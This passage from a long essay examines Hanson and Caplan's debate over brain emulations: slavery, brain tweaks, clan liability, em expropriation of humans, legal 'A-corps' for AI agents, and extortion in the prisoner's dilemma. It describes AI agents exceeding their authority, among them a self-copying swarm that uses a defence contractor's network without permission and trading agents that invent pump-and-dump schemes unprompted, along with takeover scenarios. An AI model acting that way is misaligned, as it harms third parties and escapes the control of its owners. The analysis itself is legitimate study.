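Once competition had pushed pay almost to the cost of running a copy, slavery would save an owner next to nothing, as Hanson argued in the book. The early years are more troubling. Hanson expected wages to be as much as four times the cost of hardware when about 1,000 people had been scanned, and presumably higher before that. Slavery would be most tempting then, which is also when Caplan expects humans to control everything. If laws protected the first ems, the temptation might pass before anyone could act on it, but without such laws, owners would have large fortunes to defend slavery later.

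Hanson argued that the first scans would destroy the brain, and that the people worth scanning would be successful professionals in a world that forbids slavery. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, he concluded that either the first people scanned would expect decent treatment or somebody would have to kill them against their will. That expectation protects them only if they are right about what will happen to their copies, and a stolen copy would have no say in how it is treated.

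Speed is a bigger practical obstacle for human slave-owners. Hanson's typical em runs a thousand times as fast as a human. Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's five steps, pointed out that an owner who checked on such workers once a day would leave them alone for years of their own time (2.7 years at exactly a thousand times human speed), like sailors on the longest voyages a few centuries ago. Em managers would have to hold day-to-day control, and they might need more initiative than a docile person has. Hanson similarly asked another reader how much control stockholders really have over large companies today.

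The two economists also tested how much of the book depended on this dispute. Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages, and Caplan reported at Econlib that Hanson was "only 80% wrong". In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 19 clear verdicts in the same quotations, 12 of them (63 percent) against him. Six of those 12 came from Caplan's belief that ems would be like robots, with no disagreements, no upsetting life events and no clans of their own. Without that belief, the figure would have been 31 percent. The sample is tiny, but the forecasts about clans and their personalities seem to depend heavily on how docile ems would be.

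Caplan's final argument for docility was that obedient slaves are cheaper because owners needn't spend money on frightening them, as plantation owners did when they sent rebellious slaves to "breakers". Hanson replied in an addition to the Overcoming Bias post *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility would be worth so much only if rebellions were frequent and costly. Owners would then have to put up with either the rebellions or the dull work of extremely docile people, and employers of free workers would outcompete them either way. Hanson's reply is probably the best argument in the exchange, but it assumes that docile people do dull work. Employers could choose from billions of humans and would need only one brilliant, obedient person per trade.

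By October, Hanson and Caplan's argument had moved to who would be in charge. The Soho Forum's *Robots will eventually dominate the world* (2023) records their public debate, in which Hanson defended the resolution that robots would dominate the world and eliminate humans' ability to earn wages. Caplan complained afterwards, at Econlib (2016), that Hanson used "dominate" so loosely that, by that usage, tractors already dominated farming.

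Hanson later read a collection of advice that slave owners in the American South had written for one another. In Overcoming Bias' *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition*, he reported that most of the threats of pain seemed to have little to do with getting more work done. Owners punished people for breaking rules about when to sleep, whom to marry, what to wear and which church to attend. Overseers made things worse, because an owner could see a good harvest more easily than the lasting harm to the people who had gathered it. Hanson wrote that a more competitive future will have more of this detailed control if it makes workers more productive, but that competition will eliminate it if it mostly gratifies the people in control. Caplan's forecast depends on such control making skilled workers more productive, and apart from the Soviet physicists he offered little evidence that it does.

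### Stimulants and switches

Alexander accepts most of Hanson's forecast but thinks the workers would not stay recognisably human for long. Hanson allows for "tweaks", small changes to an emulated brain that engineers could make without fully understanding how it works, and he expects about 1,000 useful ones. Some ems might use them to suppress sexual desire, for example. Alexander points out that an antidepressant can already do that, and asks what else employers would try if they could test each tweak on thousands of copies and restore any that went wrong.

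One candidate is a better version of the stimulants people take to concentrate. An emulation has no heart to damage, and engineers could apply the effect only to the brain areas where it was useful. Alexander worried that workers would become unable to let their minds drift, and that a contract lawyer who began to wonder about philosophy would get a larger dose.

Another possibility is control of the brain's reward centres. Workers who controlled their own could feel wonderful at any time, which would make arguments about leisure pointless, but a boss who controlled them could make workers want nothing except the present task. Alexander thought this would be worse than slavery, since a slave can at least wish to be free. It would also weaken Hanson's argument that resentment makes slaves unproductive, because these workers would feel no resentment.

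Alexander saw these tweaks as a step towards an economy without people, an idea he took from the philosopher Nick Land. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its staff work to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its batteries help a mother drive her child to football practice. Software then replaces the staff, the inventor and the executive, each time because the change is profitable. Later the shareholders are banks run by software, and the customers are other companies that need lorries to carry raw materials. The economy keeps growing and might settle other planets, but nobody benefits from it. Bostrom had reached a similar picture through rented mental modules, and neither version requires anyone to rob anyone else.

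In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that much of what Alexander feared losing is useful. Breaks make even motivated people more productive. A wandering mind notices problems and opportunities that a focused one misses. Workers who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to those who build relationships, and love and sex help to build them. Hanson gave Alexander as an example, saying that he has a demanding job and also writes long essays, and that an em economy would want to copy him much as he is.

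The reply is convincing for long-lived ems, such as managers or the specialists from whom clans make their spurs. It is much weaker for the spurs, which Hanson himself expects to do most of the work. A spur with an hour to live doesn't need a break, has no career to advance, and will forget any opportunity it doesn't write down. An employer could keep one curious, sociable lawyer to find new ideas and tweak every spur made from her to attend only to the contract. The original would remain recognisably human, but her clan would spend most of its hours as Alexander described.

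How far ems were tweaked would depend partly on the savings. One of Hanson's readers noted that any company would prefer an em that did the same work with 10 percent less processing power. Where pay barely covers costs, that saving would push out everyone who refused the change. Hanson acknowledged that he could give no long-term assurances. He expected complexity to protect the main human capacities for a while, because engineers can't easily remove one part of a brain without disturbing the rest. He thought that inclinations towards things like art, sex or parenting would weaken first.

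## Would clans obey the law and respect owners? 2016–2026

An inclination to keep promises might weaken too, if workers without it earned more. But Hanson's forecast doesn't require ems to be honest by temperament. Ems who cared only about money would still obey laws that made cheating unprofitable, and he expects the em economy to have such laws. In *Rules*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, he warns that weak enforcement would reward "cheating to create apparent success" as well as honest success.

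Courts can make cheating a losing strategy without catching most cheats. Suppose that in each round of copying, cheating lets a lineage grow 5 percent faster than its honest rivals, but a court catches it with probability *q* and takes a share *L* of its wealth. In the long run, the lineage's wealth relative to its rivals' changes by a factor of 1.05 × (1 − *L*)^*q* per round. The table shows the value of *q* at which the advantage disappears.

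| Share of its wealth that a caught lineage loses | Chance of getting caught, per round, that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|
| 10% | 46% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 90% | 2% |

A court that could take nine tenths of a clan's computers would have to catch it cheating only about once in 47 rounds, while a court that could impose only small fines would have to catch it nearly every other round. The argument that law-abiding clans would win therefore depends on courts being able to catch cheats and collect from them, however large the clan.

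### Saved copies as witnesses

Copying would make evidence much easier to get. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save an archive copy of themselves at least every five minutes of their own time. If a client accused a lawyer of knowingly inserting a fraudulent clause, the court could start the copy saved just before she wrote it and ask what she knew. Ems might also read the surface of each other's minds, which would help courts recognise lies. Experiments on spurs could reveal a judge's unconscious biases.

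The saved lawyer might lie as readily as the later one, because she has the same character and, if her clan will pay the fine, the same reason to protect it. A court might do better to question a dozen copies separately and compare their stories, or to wake one in what looked like an ordinary morning at the office. Someone outside the clan would also have to hold the archives, because a clan that kept its own could delete the incriminating hours.

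Wider surveillance would help catch thieves, and secure computers would prevent some thefts. Caplan doubted that computers could ever be secure from theft. Hanson pointed to operating systems with a core that programmers have proved secure, and to designs that limit what each part of a system can do. Neither kind of system would protect a clan's customers from a guard who belonged to the thief's clan.

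Hanson also worries that political coalitions could influence em courts. He interprets some rules of evidence, such as the bans on hearsay and on judging a person by statistics about a group, as ways to protect verdicts from coalitions in the wider society. Clans may form stronger coalitions than families do, so em courts might need more rules of this kind. But copying makes the ban on group statistics hard to defend. If one copy of the lawyer has embezzled from her clients, that is evidence about another copy made from her last week, and lenders would take it into account.

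### Debts that the whole clan must pay

In 1994 Hanson only raised the possibility of holding all copies responsible for what one of them did, but by 2016 he expected clans to be the normal unit of legal liability. Medieval Europe had a similar arrangement, which the economic historian Avner Greif describes in *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*. In the three centuries before about 1350, merchants from distant towns sold to each other on credit, although no impartial court had authority over them all.

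Suppose a merchant from Florence failed to pay one from London. If the Florentine court refused to compensate the Londoner, the London court would seize the goods of any Florentine in its jurisdiction. Florence could avoid this only by giving up its trade with London. Even a court that favoured its own citizens therefore had a reason to make them pay foreigners. A lender didn't need to know anything about the borrower's past, or expect to meet him again, as long as he could prove which town the borrower came from.

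The system also covered people who had no future to lose. A merchant on his last voyage could cheat without harming his own prospects, but his town would go on trading after he died. A spur with an hour to live is like that merchant, and its clan is like the town.

Greif found that the system was in decline by the late thirteenth century. Trade had made the towns larger, more numerous and more varied, which made the system less efficient and reduced citizens' support for it. It might last longer among clans, since Hanson expects that ems could usually verify whom they were dealing with, and copies of one person have more in common than the citizens of a town. But a branch of tax lawyers that had worked honestly for centuries might not want to pay for what a branch of swindlers had done.

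Without courts, collective liability can lead to feuds. *State, Clan, and Liberty*, Kling's review of a book by the legal historian Mark Weiner, describes societies in which the extended family answers for each member's wrongs. When families can't agree on compensation, they take revenge, and excessive revenge provokes more. In Gaza in 2006, human rights observers traced 214 acts of revenge to clan feuds, with 90 deaths and 336 injuries. Feuds there began with incidents as small as a collision between a car and a donkey cart. Weiner also describes clan societies whose members would be ashamed to give a stranger a poor meal but feel no guilt about cheating him in a sale.

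### What a clan would lose by stealing

If all of a clan's customers would leave after one member stole, the clan has in effect posted a bond for each member's good behaviour. The size of the bond depends on four numbers, given here for a clan of copied lawyers who each cost $10,000 a year to run and earn $12,000.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | chance that customers detect the theft and trace it to the clan | 0.5 |
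| *N* | number of copies in the clan | 100,000 |
| *s* | each copy's yearly pay above its running costs | $2,000 |
| *δ* | value today of a dollar received next year | 0.909 (10 percent interest) |

If the customers leave, the clan loses *N·s* next year and every year after that. In today's money this is *N·s*·(*δ* + *δ*² + …), which adds up to *N·s*·*δ*/(1 − *δ*). The clan is better off honest if its gain from the theft, *G*, satisfies

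*G* < *q·N·s*·*δ*/(1 − *δ*)

With these numbers *δ*/(1 − *δ*) is 10, so the bond is 0.5 × 100,000 × $2,000 × 10, or $1 billion. For a lawyer without a clan, *N* is 1 and the bond is only $10,000. A client handing over $500,000 for a house purchase would be much safer with the clan.

The formula describes the clan's interest, which may differ from the thief's. A copy who cared only about herself could still steal the $500,000 and leave her relatives to face the consequences. To prevent this, the clan would have to watch its members closely or descend from someone whose copies cared about each other.

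The bond also deters much less when the whole clan plans a theft together. If every copy steals an amount *g* at the same time, the gain is *N·g*, and *N* cancels from both sides of the inequality. Each lawyer is then deterred only from stealing less than $10,000, as if she had no clan. If each of the 100,000 lawyers held $30,000 of clients' money, the clan could take $3 billion and forfeit a bond worth $1 billion. Even if customers were certain to find out, the bond would be worth only $2 billion.

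Clients could limit the danger by never trusting one clan with too much money at once. A family buying a house sees only its own lawyer and could easily overlook the total, so an insurer or regulator would have to add up how much the whole clan was holding. If a clan supplied a city's police, nobody would be left to stop it from stealing. It could then take far more than 100,000 separate thieves could, and its gain would grow faster than its numbers.

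### Honesty on a subsistence wage

Low pay weakens the bond even against a lone thief. Competition among clans pushes *s* towards zero, and the bond shrinks with it.

| Yearly pay of each copy | Bond of a clan of 100,000 copies | Bond per copy if all steal together |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $1 billion | $10,000 |
| $11,000 | $500 million | $5,000 |
| $10,100 | $50 million | $500 |
| $10,000 | nothing | nothing |

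The economists Klein and Leffler analysed the general problem in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). In their model, customers can't judge quality before they buy, no court enforces promises about it, and sellers don't value honesty for its own sake. Customers talk to each other, so a seller who cheats one loses them all. But every seller still cheats when the price only just covers the cost of honest work, because a seller who makes no profit loses nothing when the customers leave. Customers foresee this and will pay only for the lowest quality.

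Honest work reappears only if customers pay more than it costs, and Klein and Leffler liken the extra to "protection money". In the lawyers' trade, if each lawyer could steal $5,000, sensible clients would turn away anyone who offered to work for $10,000 and insist on paying at least $11,000. This is an important objection to Hanson's expectation that most wage premiums would disappear. Either em courts would have to be good enough to replace reputation, or trusted trades would pay more than subsistence. Adam Smith, whom Klein and Leffler quote, gave a similar explanation for the high wages of goldsmiths and jewellers.

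The extra pay would attract new clans, but they couldn't win clients by charging less, because clients would distrust a low price. Instead, they would spend money on things that would become worthless if they cheated, such as advertising, and this spending would serve as collateral. Human professionals provide some of that collateral through long training. Copying makes training a poor guarantee, because a large clan can spread the cost of training one lawyer over many copies.

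Klein and Leffler also show that the premium fails if everyone knows when a seller will stop trading. The seller will cheat in the last period, so customers won't pay extra then, which leaves the seller with nothing to lose in the period before, and so on back to the start. Uncertainty about the date can prevent this. Hanson expects ems to become too inflexible to compete after a few centuries of their own time, so clans' careers would end, though few could predict exactly when.

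The em economy's speed is a further problem. Hanson's working estimate is that it doubles every month. If investments doubled that fast, a dollar next month would be worth 50 cents now, and *δ*/(1 − *δ*) would be 1 for a one-month period. The lawyers' premium is about $167 a month, so their bond would be about $8.3 million instead of $1 billion.

A clan that expected to grow with the economy would have more to lose. If its numbers rose by 90 percent a month, its bond would be about $158 million. Klein and Leffler similarly note that sellers who expect growing demand need a smaller premium to stay honest. Customers would therefore have most to fear from clans in decline.

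### Why industrial societies weakened their clans

A clan that is liable for its members needs the power to supervise them, and the same power makes it better at favouring them. For example, a manager copied from the lawyer might hire a clan-mate instead of a better candidate. If the clan gains $2,000 a year and the employer loses $5,000, a manager loyal to her clan will make that hire whenever she can get away with it.

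Hanson thought employers would resist this. He replied on Overcoming Bias to futurists who expect clans of copies to cooperate so well that they transform the economy. He argued that family clans already cooperate well, but industrial societies have deliberately given up much of that advantage because industry needs people who will move house, change jobs and deal fairly with colleagues from other families. He expected em firms and cities to be wary of clans for the same reasons and to avoid relying too heavily on any one of them.

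His evidence is in *Beware Extended Family*, a post on Overcoming Bias that collects research on strong families. People in such families tend to be happier and healthier, but they move home less often, trust strangers less and take less interest in politics. One study followed 124 changes of management in Canadian family firms. The share price fell by 3.2 percent over three days when the new manager came from the family, but didn't fall significantly when an outsider took over. He also quotes research more favourable to families, including a finding that companies controlled by their founding family were worth more and carried less debt.

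According to Greif and Tabellini's *Cultural and Institutional Bifurcation*, cooperation in China rested mainly on the clan, where moral ties and reputation among relatives did much to sustain it. In medieval Europe it rested more on the city, whose members came from different families and relied more on outside enforcement. *The clan and the corporation* (Greif and Tabellini, 2017) adds that loyalty within a group makes its rules easier to enforce. According to Fondazione Pirelli's summary of a later book by Greif, Tabellini and Joel Mokyr, both kinds of organisation shared risks, ran schools and settled disputes. Clans were therefore a workable way to organise a society, and copies would find them even easier to run.

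The medieval Church may have caused part of the difference. *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, a 2019 *Science* article by Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, links the unusual individualism and trust of strangers in some Western countries to the Western Church's long campaign against strong kin networks. The campaign included restrictions on cousin marriage. In George Mason University's *New research tests correlation between Catholic Church and intensive kinship*, Schulz describes it as a "systematic dismantling" of extended families, clans and lineages.

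Harvard University's *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019) reports that diplomats in New York from countries with more cousin marriage got more parking tickets and paid fewer of them. Diplomatic immunity makes this a useful test of how people behave when nobody can force them to pay. But it compares whole countries, which differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not know whether trust in strangers makes countries richer or wealth makes people more trusting. One of them, Jonathan Beauchamp, also stressed that close families provide a financial safety net.

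The European example supports Hanson only in part. If Schulz and colleagues are right, a powerful Church broke up the clans there, so they didn't lose to fairer rivals through competition alone. Weiner argues that a strong state has to keep breaking clans up, and Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* summarizes his view as a warning that they will otherwise return. Kling found this plausible but doubted that a strong central government was the only alternative to clans.

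Competition might favour em cities that suppress nepotism but also favour nepotistic clans within each city. Suppose fair cities grow 2 percent faster than corrupt ones, but a nepotistic clan grows 5 percent faster than its neighbours. Nepotism will then spread within every city that can't detect it, gradually making the fair cities corrupt. Hanson's argument works only if employers and city governments can recognise favouritism well enough to make it unprofitable.

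### Would ems rob their human shareholders?

Human owners would be a harder test of ems' respect for the law than any clan. In the passage Econlib quotes from *The Age of Em*, Hanson points out that ordinary humans would originally own everything from which the em economy grew. They could keep land, shares and patents and live like retirees. People today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because of social ties and partly because doing so would endanger the legal and financial system everyone relies on. Ems would not expect to become human, but retired ems would be vulnerable in much the same way as humans.

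Hanson says this hope depends on ems and humans using the same or closely connected institutions and keeping many direct social ties. He made a similar argument in his 2009 Overcoming Bias post *Prefer Law to Values*, that humans are safe if robots keep the peace with them under the same law robots use among themselves. A separate law for humans would give little protection, because ems could abolish it without putting their own property at risk.

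Even with a shared law, whether the ems would gain from robbing humans would depend on how much the humans owned. Suppose the robbery would cause a panic that destroyed a fifth of all wealth. If the ems already owned 95 percent of everything, they would end up with 80 percent of the original total and be poorer. If they owned only 40 percent, they would double their wealth. On these assumptions, the ems gain from the robbery whenever the humans' share is larger than the share that the panic destroys.

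Humans might be worth robbing for a long time, because Hanson expects their share of income to fall slowly. If they started with 90 percent of all wealth, and their wealth doubled 5 percent less often than the ems' wealth, they would still own about 80 percent after the ems' wealth had doubled 24 times. At one doubling a month, that would take two years, which is as long as Hanson expects the em era to last.

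Ems could also take humans' property by legal means, which would frighten other owners less. A tax that applied only to beings with biological bodies might destroy 2 percent of wealth instead of 20 percent. Humans could do little to vote it down. Hanson thinks one vote per em would work badly but votes in proportion to mental speed might be feasible. Under that rule, with 10 billion humans and a trillion ems each running a thousand times as fast, humans would have about one vote in 100,000.

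### Caplan's 40 percent

Caplan replied that Hanson's hope looked much weaker given how fast ems live, since they would experience millennia in a single human year. He calculated that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40 percent. That figure implies about 100 generations per human year (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39 percent), or 2,500 subjective years at 25 years per generation. Hanson's typical em runs a thousand times as fast as a human, which would mean 40 generations per human year and a risk of 18 percent.

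The calculation assumes that each generation independently has the same 0.5 percent chance of robbing humans. But the 0.5 percent may instead express uncertainty about what kind of em world will arise. The table keeps the first generation's chance at 0.5 percent but distributes the risk differently among the possible em worlds.

| Possible em worlds | Chance that humans lose everything within 100 generations |
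|---|---|
| All have a risk of 0.5% per generation | 39% |
| One in 10 has a risk of 5% per generation, and the rest are safe | 10% |
| One in 100 has a risk of 50% per generation, and the rest are safe | 1% |

The lower rows are more plausible for ems than they would be for humans, because successive generations of ems would be copied from the same few scanned people. If a thousand clans had considered robbing humans and decided against it, their next copies would start with the same values and probably decide the same way, unless their circumstances had changed.

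Some changes over time, however, would raise the risk. Humans would matter less as customers, clans would get better at organising, and copies trained for ruthlessness might become the ancestors of later ones. If the chance started at 0.5 percent and rose by 0.02 percentage points with each generation, it would be almost 2.5 percent by the hundredth, and the total risk over the hundred generations would be 78 percent.

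Generations also may not be the right unit. Fast ems would have plenty of thinking time to plot, but the temptation to revolt may depend more on how quickly wealth and weapons change. If the risk were 0.5 percent for each doubling of the economy, a year with 12 doublings would carry a risk of about 6 percent. Caplan's number is therefore one point in a very wide range, though he was right that a small risk per generation isn't reassuring by itself.

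Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that Caplan had mistaken "a reasonable hope" for a promise, and that he could say little about what would happen to humans after the year or two of the em era. He did not dispute the arithmetic. Caplan replied at Econlib that his argument implied humans would probably be wiped out one year in, and asked what was wrong with it. After their October debate, Caplan reported at Econlib (2016) that Hanson had admitted to a 30 percent chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year. Hanson commented that he had meant to say at most 30 percent. The two were closer on this than the rest of their quarrel suggests, although Caplan expected ems to be too docile to try.

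### Property when AIs do the work

AI agents have since made part of this problem practical, because companies already run many copies of the same model. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user in 2030 who accepts an AI's offer to speed up a slow internet connection. The AI makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' AIs. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because something in the swarm has used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AIs no longer exist, the others deny responsibility, and nobody can tell how many separate agents were involved.

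They argue that tracing each action to a human is necessary but not enough. Owners can't supervise every decision an AI makes, and an AI may pursue goals its owner never gave it. They cite research in which AI agents trained to trade stocks developed "pump-and-dump" schemes, driving up a price in order to sell, though no human had asked them to. Punishing only the owners would be like punishing only Wal-Mart when an employee murdered somebody. The law would therefore also need some way to punish AIs, and punishment works only on an agent that has something to lose.

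Clan liability would be a crude way to do this for AI models, because copies of one model may work for millions of unrelated users with different instructions and conflicting goals. Arbel and colleagues attach liability to shared property instead of shared descent. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which could own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Identifiable humans would own it and AIs would run it. Its actions would have legal effect only with a secure digital certificate, which its AI managers could use to give other AIs limited powers.

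They expect these corporations to become consistent enough to be governed. An AI manager needs money and computing power whatever its goals are, so it would share control only with AIs that wanted the same things. Corporations that trusted the wrong AIs would lose their resources and go out of business. The survivors would try to avoid fines even if none of the AIs inside them cared about the law.

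This makes the corporation's property, rather than the clan's reputation, the bond for good behavior. A rich corporation would have good reason to behave, but one that barely covered its costs would have little to lose, as in the lawyers' trade. A corporation might also move its wealth into a second one before robbing somebody. Courts could trace the money to the human owners, who might be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the crime. Bankruptcy removes corporations that manage their resources badly, but not those that steal successfully. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki had argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, on the grounds that they would be useful mostly for crime.

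Human ownership of A-corps could give people an income after they stopped working, as investments do for Hanson's retirees. Competition would discourage these payments, because corporations that reinvested all their profits would outgrow those that paid their owners, much as Bostrom's fitness-maximisers outgrow minds that spend on leisure. Most of the economy would then belong, on paper, to people who had never received any income from it, and the AIs managing their corporations would be used to keeping all the profits.

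Those owners would need a court that could make the corporation pay. Arbel and colleagues don't expect companies to adopt the system voluntarily, and suggest that governments could impose it at chokepoints such as access to computing power and American markets. Control of the data centres would matter more than the wording of the ownership law. If AIs also ran the courts, the police and the data centres, they could decide whether to honour the owners' claims.

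## Bullies against reciprocators: from 2012 theory to tournaments among AI models

Victims who can't rely on a court can still stop cooperating with whoever cheated them. Game theorists use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to study how well this works. Suppose two clans exchange work every day. Each can cooperate by doing its job properly or defect by delivering something worthless. In the usual scoring, each clan earns 3 points when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. When only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

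In a single exchange, a player scores higher by defecting. According to *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, mutual defection is also the only equilibrium when both sides know how many rounds they will play, much as Klein and Leffler's sellers cheat when everyone knows when trading will end. When the end is uncertain, the best-known strategy for encouraging cooperation is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, Axelrod found that successful strategies never defect first, retaliate when cheated, forgive, and are easy to understand.

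Retaliation deters cheating only if the two sides are likely to meet again. Suppose a clan's partner will never cooperate again after being cheated once, and each round has probability *p* of being their last. A clan that always cooperates earns an average total of 3/*p*. One that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5 + (1 − *p*)/*p*. Cooperating earns more if *p* is below 50 percent, and defecting earns more if it is above. At 10 percent, cooperating earns 30 and defecting earns 14, while at 75 percent, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 5.33. A spur with an hour to live may meet each client only once, so clients would have to retaliate against its clan.

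### A bad deal that is worth accepting

In 2012 the computational biologist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson discovered a kind of strategy that can force an unequal bargain on the other player. An extortioner with a factor of 3 ensures that, in the long run, whatever it earns above 1 is three times what the other player earns above 1. It needs to remember only the previous round. Here is one such strategy:

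| What happened in the previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates now |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 80% |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 35% |
| Only the other player cooperated | 35% |
| Both defected | 0% |

Suppose the victim always cooperates. If the extortioner cooperates in a share *x* of rounds, then *x* = 0.8*x* + 0.35(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 7/11. The victim earns 3 when the extortioner cooperates and 0 when it defects, an average of 21/11, or 1.91. The extortioner earns 3 when it cooperates and 5 when it defects, an average of 41/11, or 3.73. The extortioner's average is 30/11 above 1, three times the victim's 10/11.

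The victim can punish the extortioner only by lowering its own earnings. If it cooperates in a random half of the rounds, it earns 1.52 and the extortioner earns 2.56. If it never cooperates, both earn 1. A victim that cares only about its own earnings will therefore cooperate in every round, which also earns the extortioner the most.

Real people don't always give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes an experiment in which extortion worked better when people had a long time to learn and knew they were playing against a computer. Some people still didn't become more cooperative, either because they didn't see that cooperating would benefit them or because they refused on purpose. The researchers left open whether people would give in sooner if they knew their opponent's strategy was fixed. If so, a clan that makes every copy from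 the same saved original might be good at extortion, because its strategy would be nearly fixed. Copying could therefore make threats more believable, as well as promises.

### Extortioners that meet their own copies

Extortioners do badly against each other. Each would have to earn three times as much above 1 as the other, which is possible only if both earn exactly 1. Eventually both defect in the same round, and neither ever cooperates again. The same happens when an extortioner meets tit-for-tat, which always gets about the same score as its opponent.

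| Long-run earnings per round | Against an extortioner | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extortioner earns | 1 | 3.73 | 1 |
| An unconditional cooperator earns | 1.91 | 3 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat earns | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Among unconditional cooperators, a few extortioners earn 3.73 while everyone else earns about 3, so they multiply. Like hawks, they then meet one another more often, and they stop spreading at four ninths of the population, where everyone averages 2.52. Extortioners can't spread among reciprocators who play tit-for-tat, because an extortioner surrounded by them earns 1 while they earn nearly 3. Even when reciprocators are only 1 percent of a population of extortioners, they average 1.02 to the extortioners' 1.

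An honest population can resist extortioners even if only some of its members reciprocate. If a share *t* plays tit-for-tat and the rest always cooperate, a newly arrived extortioner averages *t* + 3.73(1 − *t*), which is less than the residents' 3 when *t* exceeds about 27 percent. Members who never retaliate are safe as long as enough others do, though their numbers can drift upwards, like those of the Mice in Maynard Smith and Price's simulations.

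Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze examined a related bully, which fixes its opponent's score instead of the ratio between the scores. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012), they matched it against win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. The bully won every match, earning 2.45 to its opponent's 2. But win-stay, lose-shift earns 3 against itself, so it drove the bully to extinction whether the bully started with 10 or 90 percent of the population. Simulations with 1,024 players gave nearly the same result. When Adami and Hintze also let strategies mutate, the bully's descendants gradually stopped being bullies, because a random change usually upsets the fine balance the strategy depends on.

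### Why some forgiveness helps

Tit-for-tat can't recover from mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns cheating each other and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. With occasional mistakes on both sides, they eventually spend equal time in all four possible outcomes and average 2.25. Clans would make mistakes too, for example when a copy misread a contract and its customers took the result for fraud.

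The biologists Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied strategies that punish defection only mildly. They called a strategy generous if it always accepts mutual cooperation but loses more than its opponent whenever the two fall short of it, so a generous player never outscores its opponent in a match. Yet when they started simulated populations of 100 with extortioners, the populations evolved towards generosity. When they allowed every strategy that remembers one round, all but very small populations spent more than 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as chance would predict.

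Their mathematics also limits how forgiving a player can safely be. In a population of 100, if selection is weak, a cheater must lose at least about half as much from the breakdown as the generous player does. In a population of three, it must lose at least four fifths as much. If players forgave more than this, cheaters would multiply.

Neither generosity nor tit-for-tat wins in every kind of tournament. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well in all kinds. A reciprocator that does well among honest partners may do poorly among players that defect at random.

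### Small groups and captive partners

Extortion, like fighting over a shared pool, does better when there are few players, because a clan can then get ahead by harming a rival. In a group of three clans, one extortioner averages 3.73 and two unconditional cooperators average 2.45. If one cooperator switches to extortion, the two extortioners average 2.36. The remaining cooperator trails them at 1.91, so it has reason to switch too, and then all three earn 1. Among 100 clans, extortioners would stop spreading at about 46.

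Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, simulated populations that could use any strategy with one round of memory. Evolution favoured extortion only when there were about ten players or fewer. In larger populations, extortion could help cooperation get started. Extortioners and unconditional defectors both earn 1 against each other, so extortioners can become common among defectors by luck, and cooperative strategies can then replace the extortioners. But if copying left a handful of enormous clans that each acted as a single player, the population would be small enough for evolution to favour extortion.

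Bullies also do well when they never play against other bullies. Hilbe and colleagues simulated two separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes living inside them, whose members played only against the other population. When both evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the microbes evolved faster, they gained at first, but in the long run the hosts became extortioners and took more than 90 percent of the gains from cooperation. The slower population wins because it changes so little that the faster one can only adapt to it.

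An emulation economy might contain several pairs like this, such as data centre owners and the minds that rent from them, or large clans and ordinary humans. Humans change slowly, but a clan that restarted every copy from one saved original might hardly change at all, so it could be the stubborn side even if its members thought a thousand times as fast as their customers. The simulated microbes, however, couldn't leave their hosts. Tenants who could move to another data centre, or customers who could hire another clan, would be harder to extort.

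### Recognising one's own kind

The extortioners in the table do badly partly because they treat their own copies like strangers. Copies could do better by cooperating among themselves and extorting everyone else. Suppose a clan of such copies uses an extortion factor of 3 and makes up 10 percent of the population, and everyone else plays tit-for-tat. Its members score 3 against one another and 1 against outsiders, an average of 1.2, while the outsiders average 2.8. At 60 percent of the population, the clan's members average 2.2 and the outsiders 1.8. The clan has to grow past half the population by some other means before it outscores the outsiders. If the outsiders always cooperated, it would outscore them from the start.

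Adami and Hintze calculated similar thresholds for their own bully, which carried a tag that let bullies identify one another. The tagged bullies took over from unconditional defectors if they started as more than 20 percent of the population. They needed more than 69 percent against players that also recognised and cooperated with their own kind. The researchers expected any advantage from tags to be brief, since victims could copy the tag or learn to recognise one another.

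Recognition can evolve without a visible tag. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) tested every pair of 164 strategies and trained new ones with evolutionary algorithms. Some trained strategies developed "handshakes", opening sequences of moves that let them identify their own kind. The strategies that best resisted invasion used handshakes. The best invaders were those trained to maximize their total score, which doesn't require beating any opponent.

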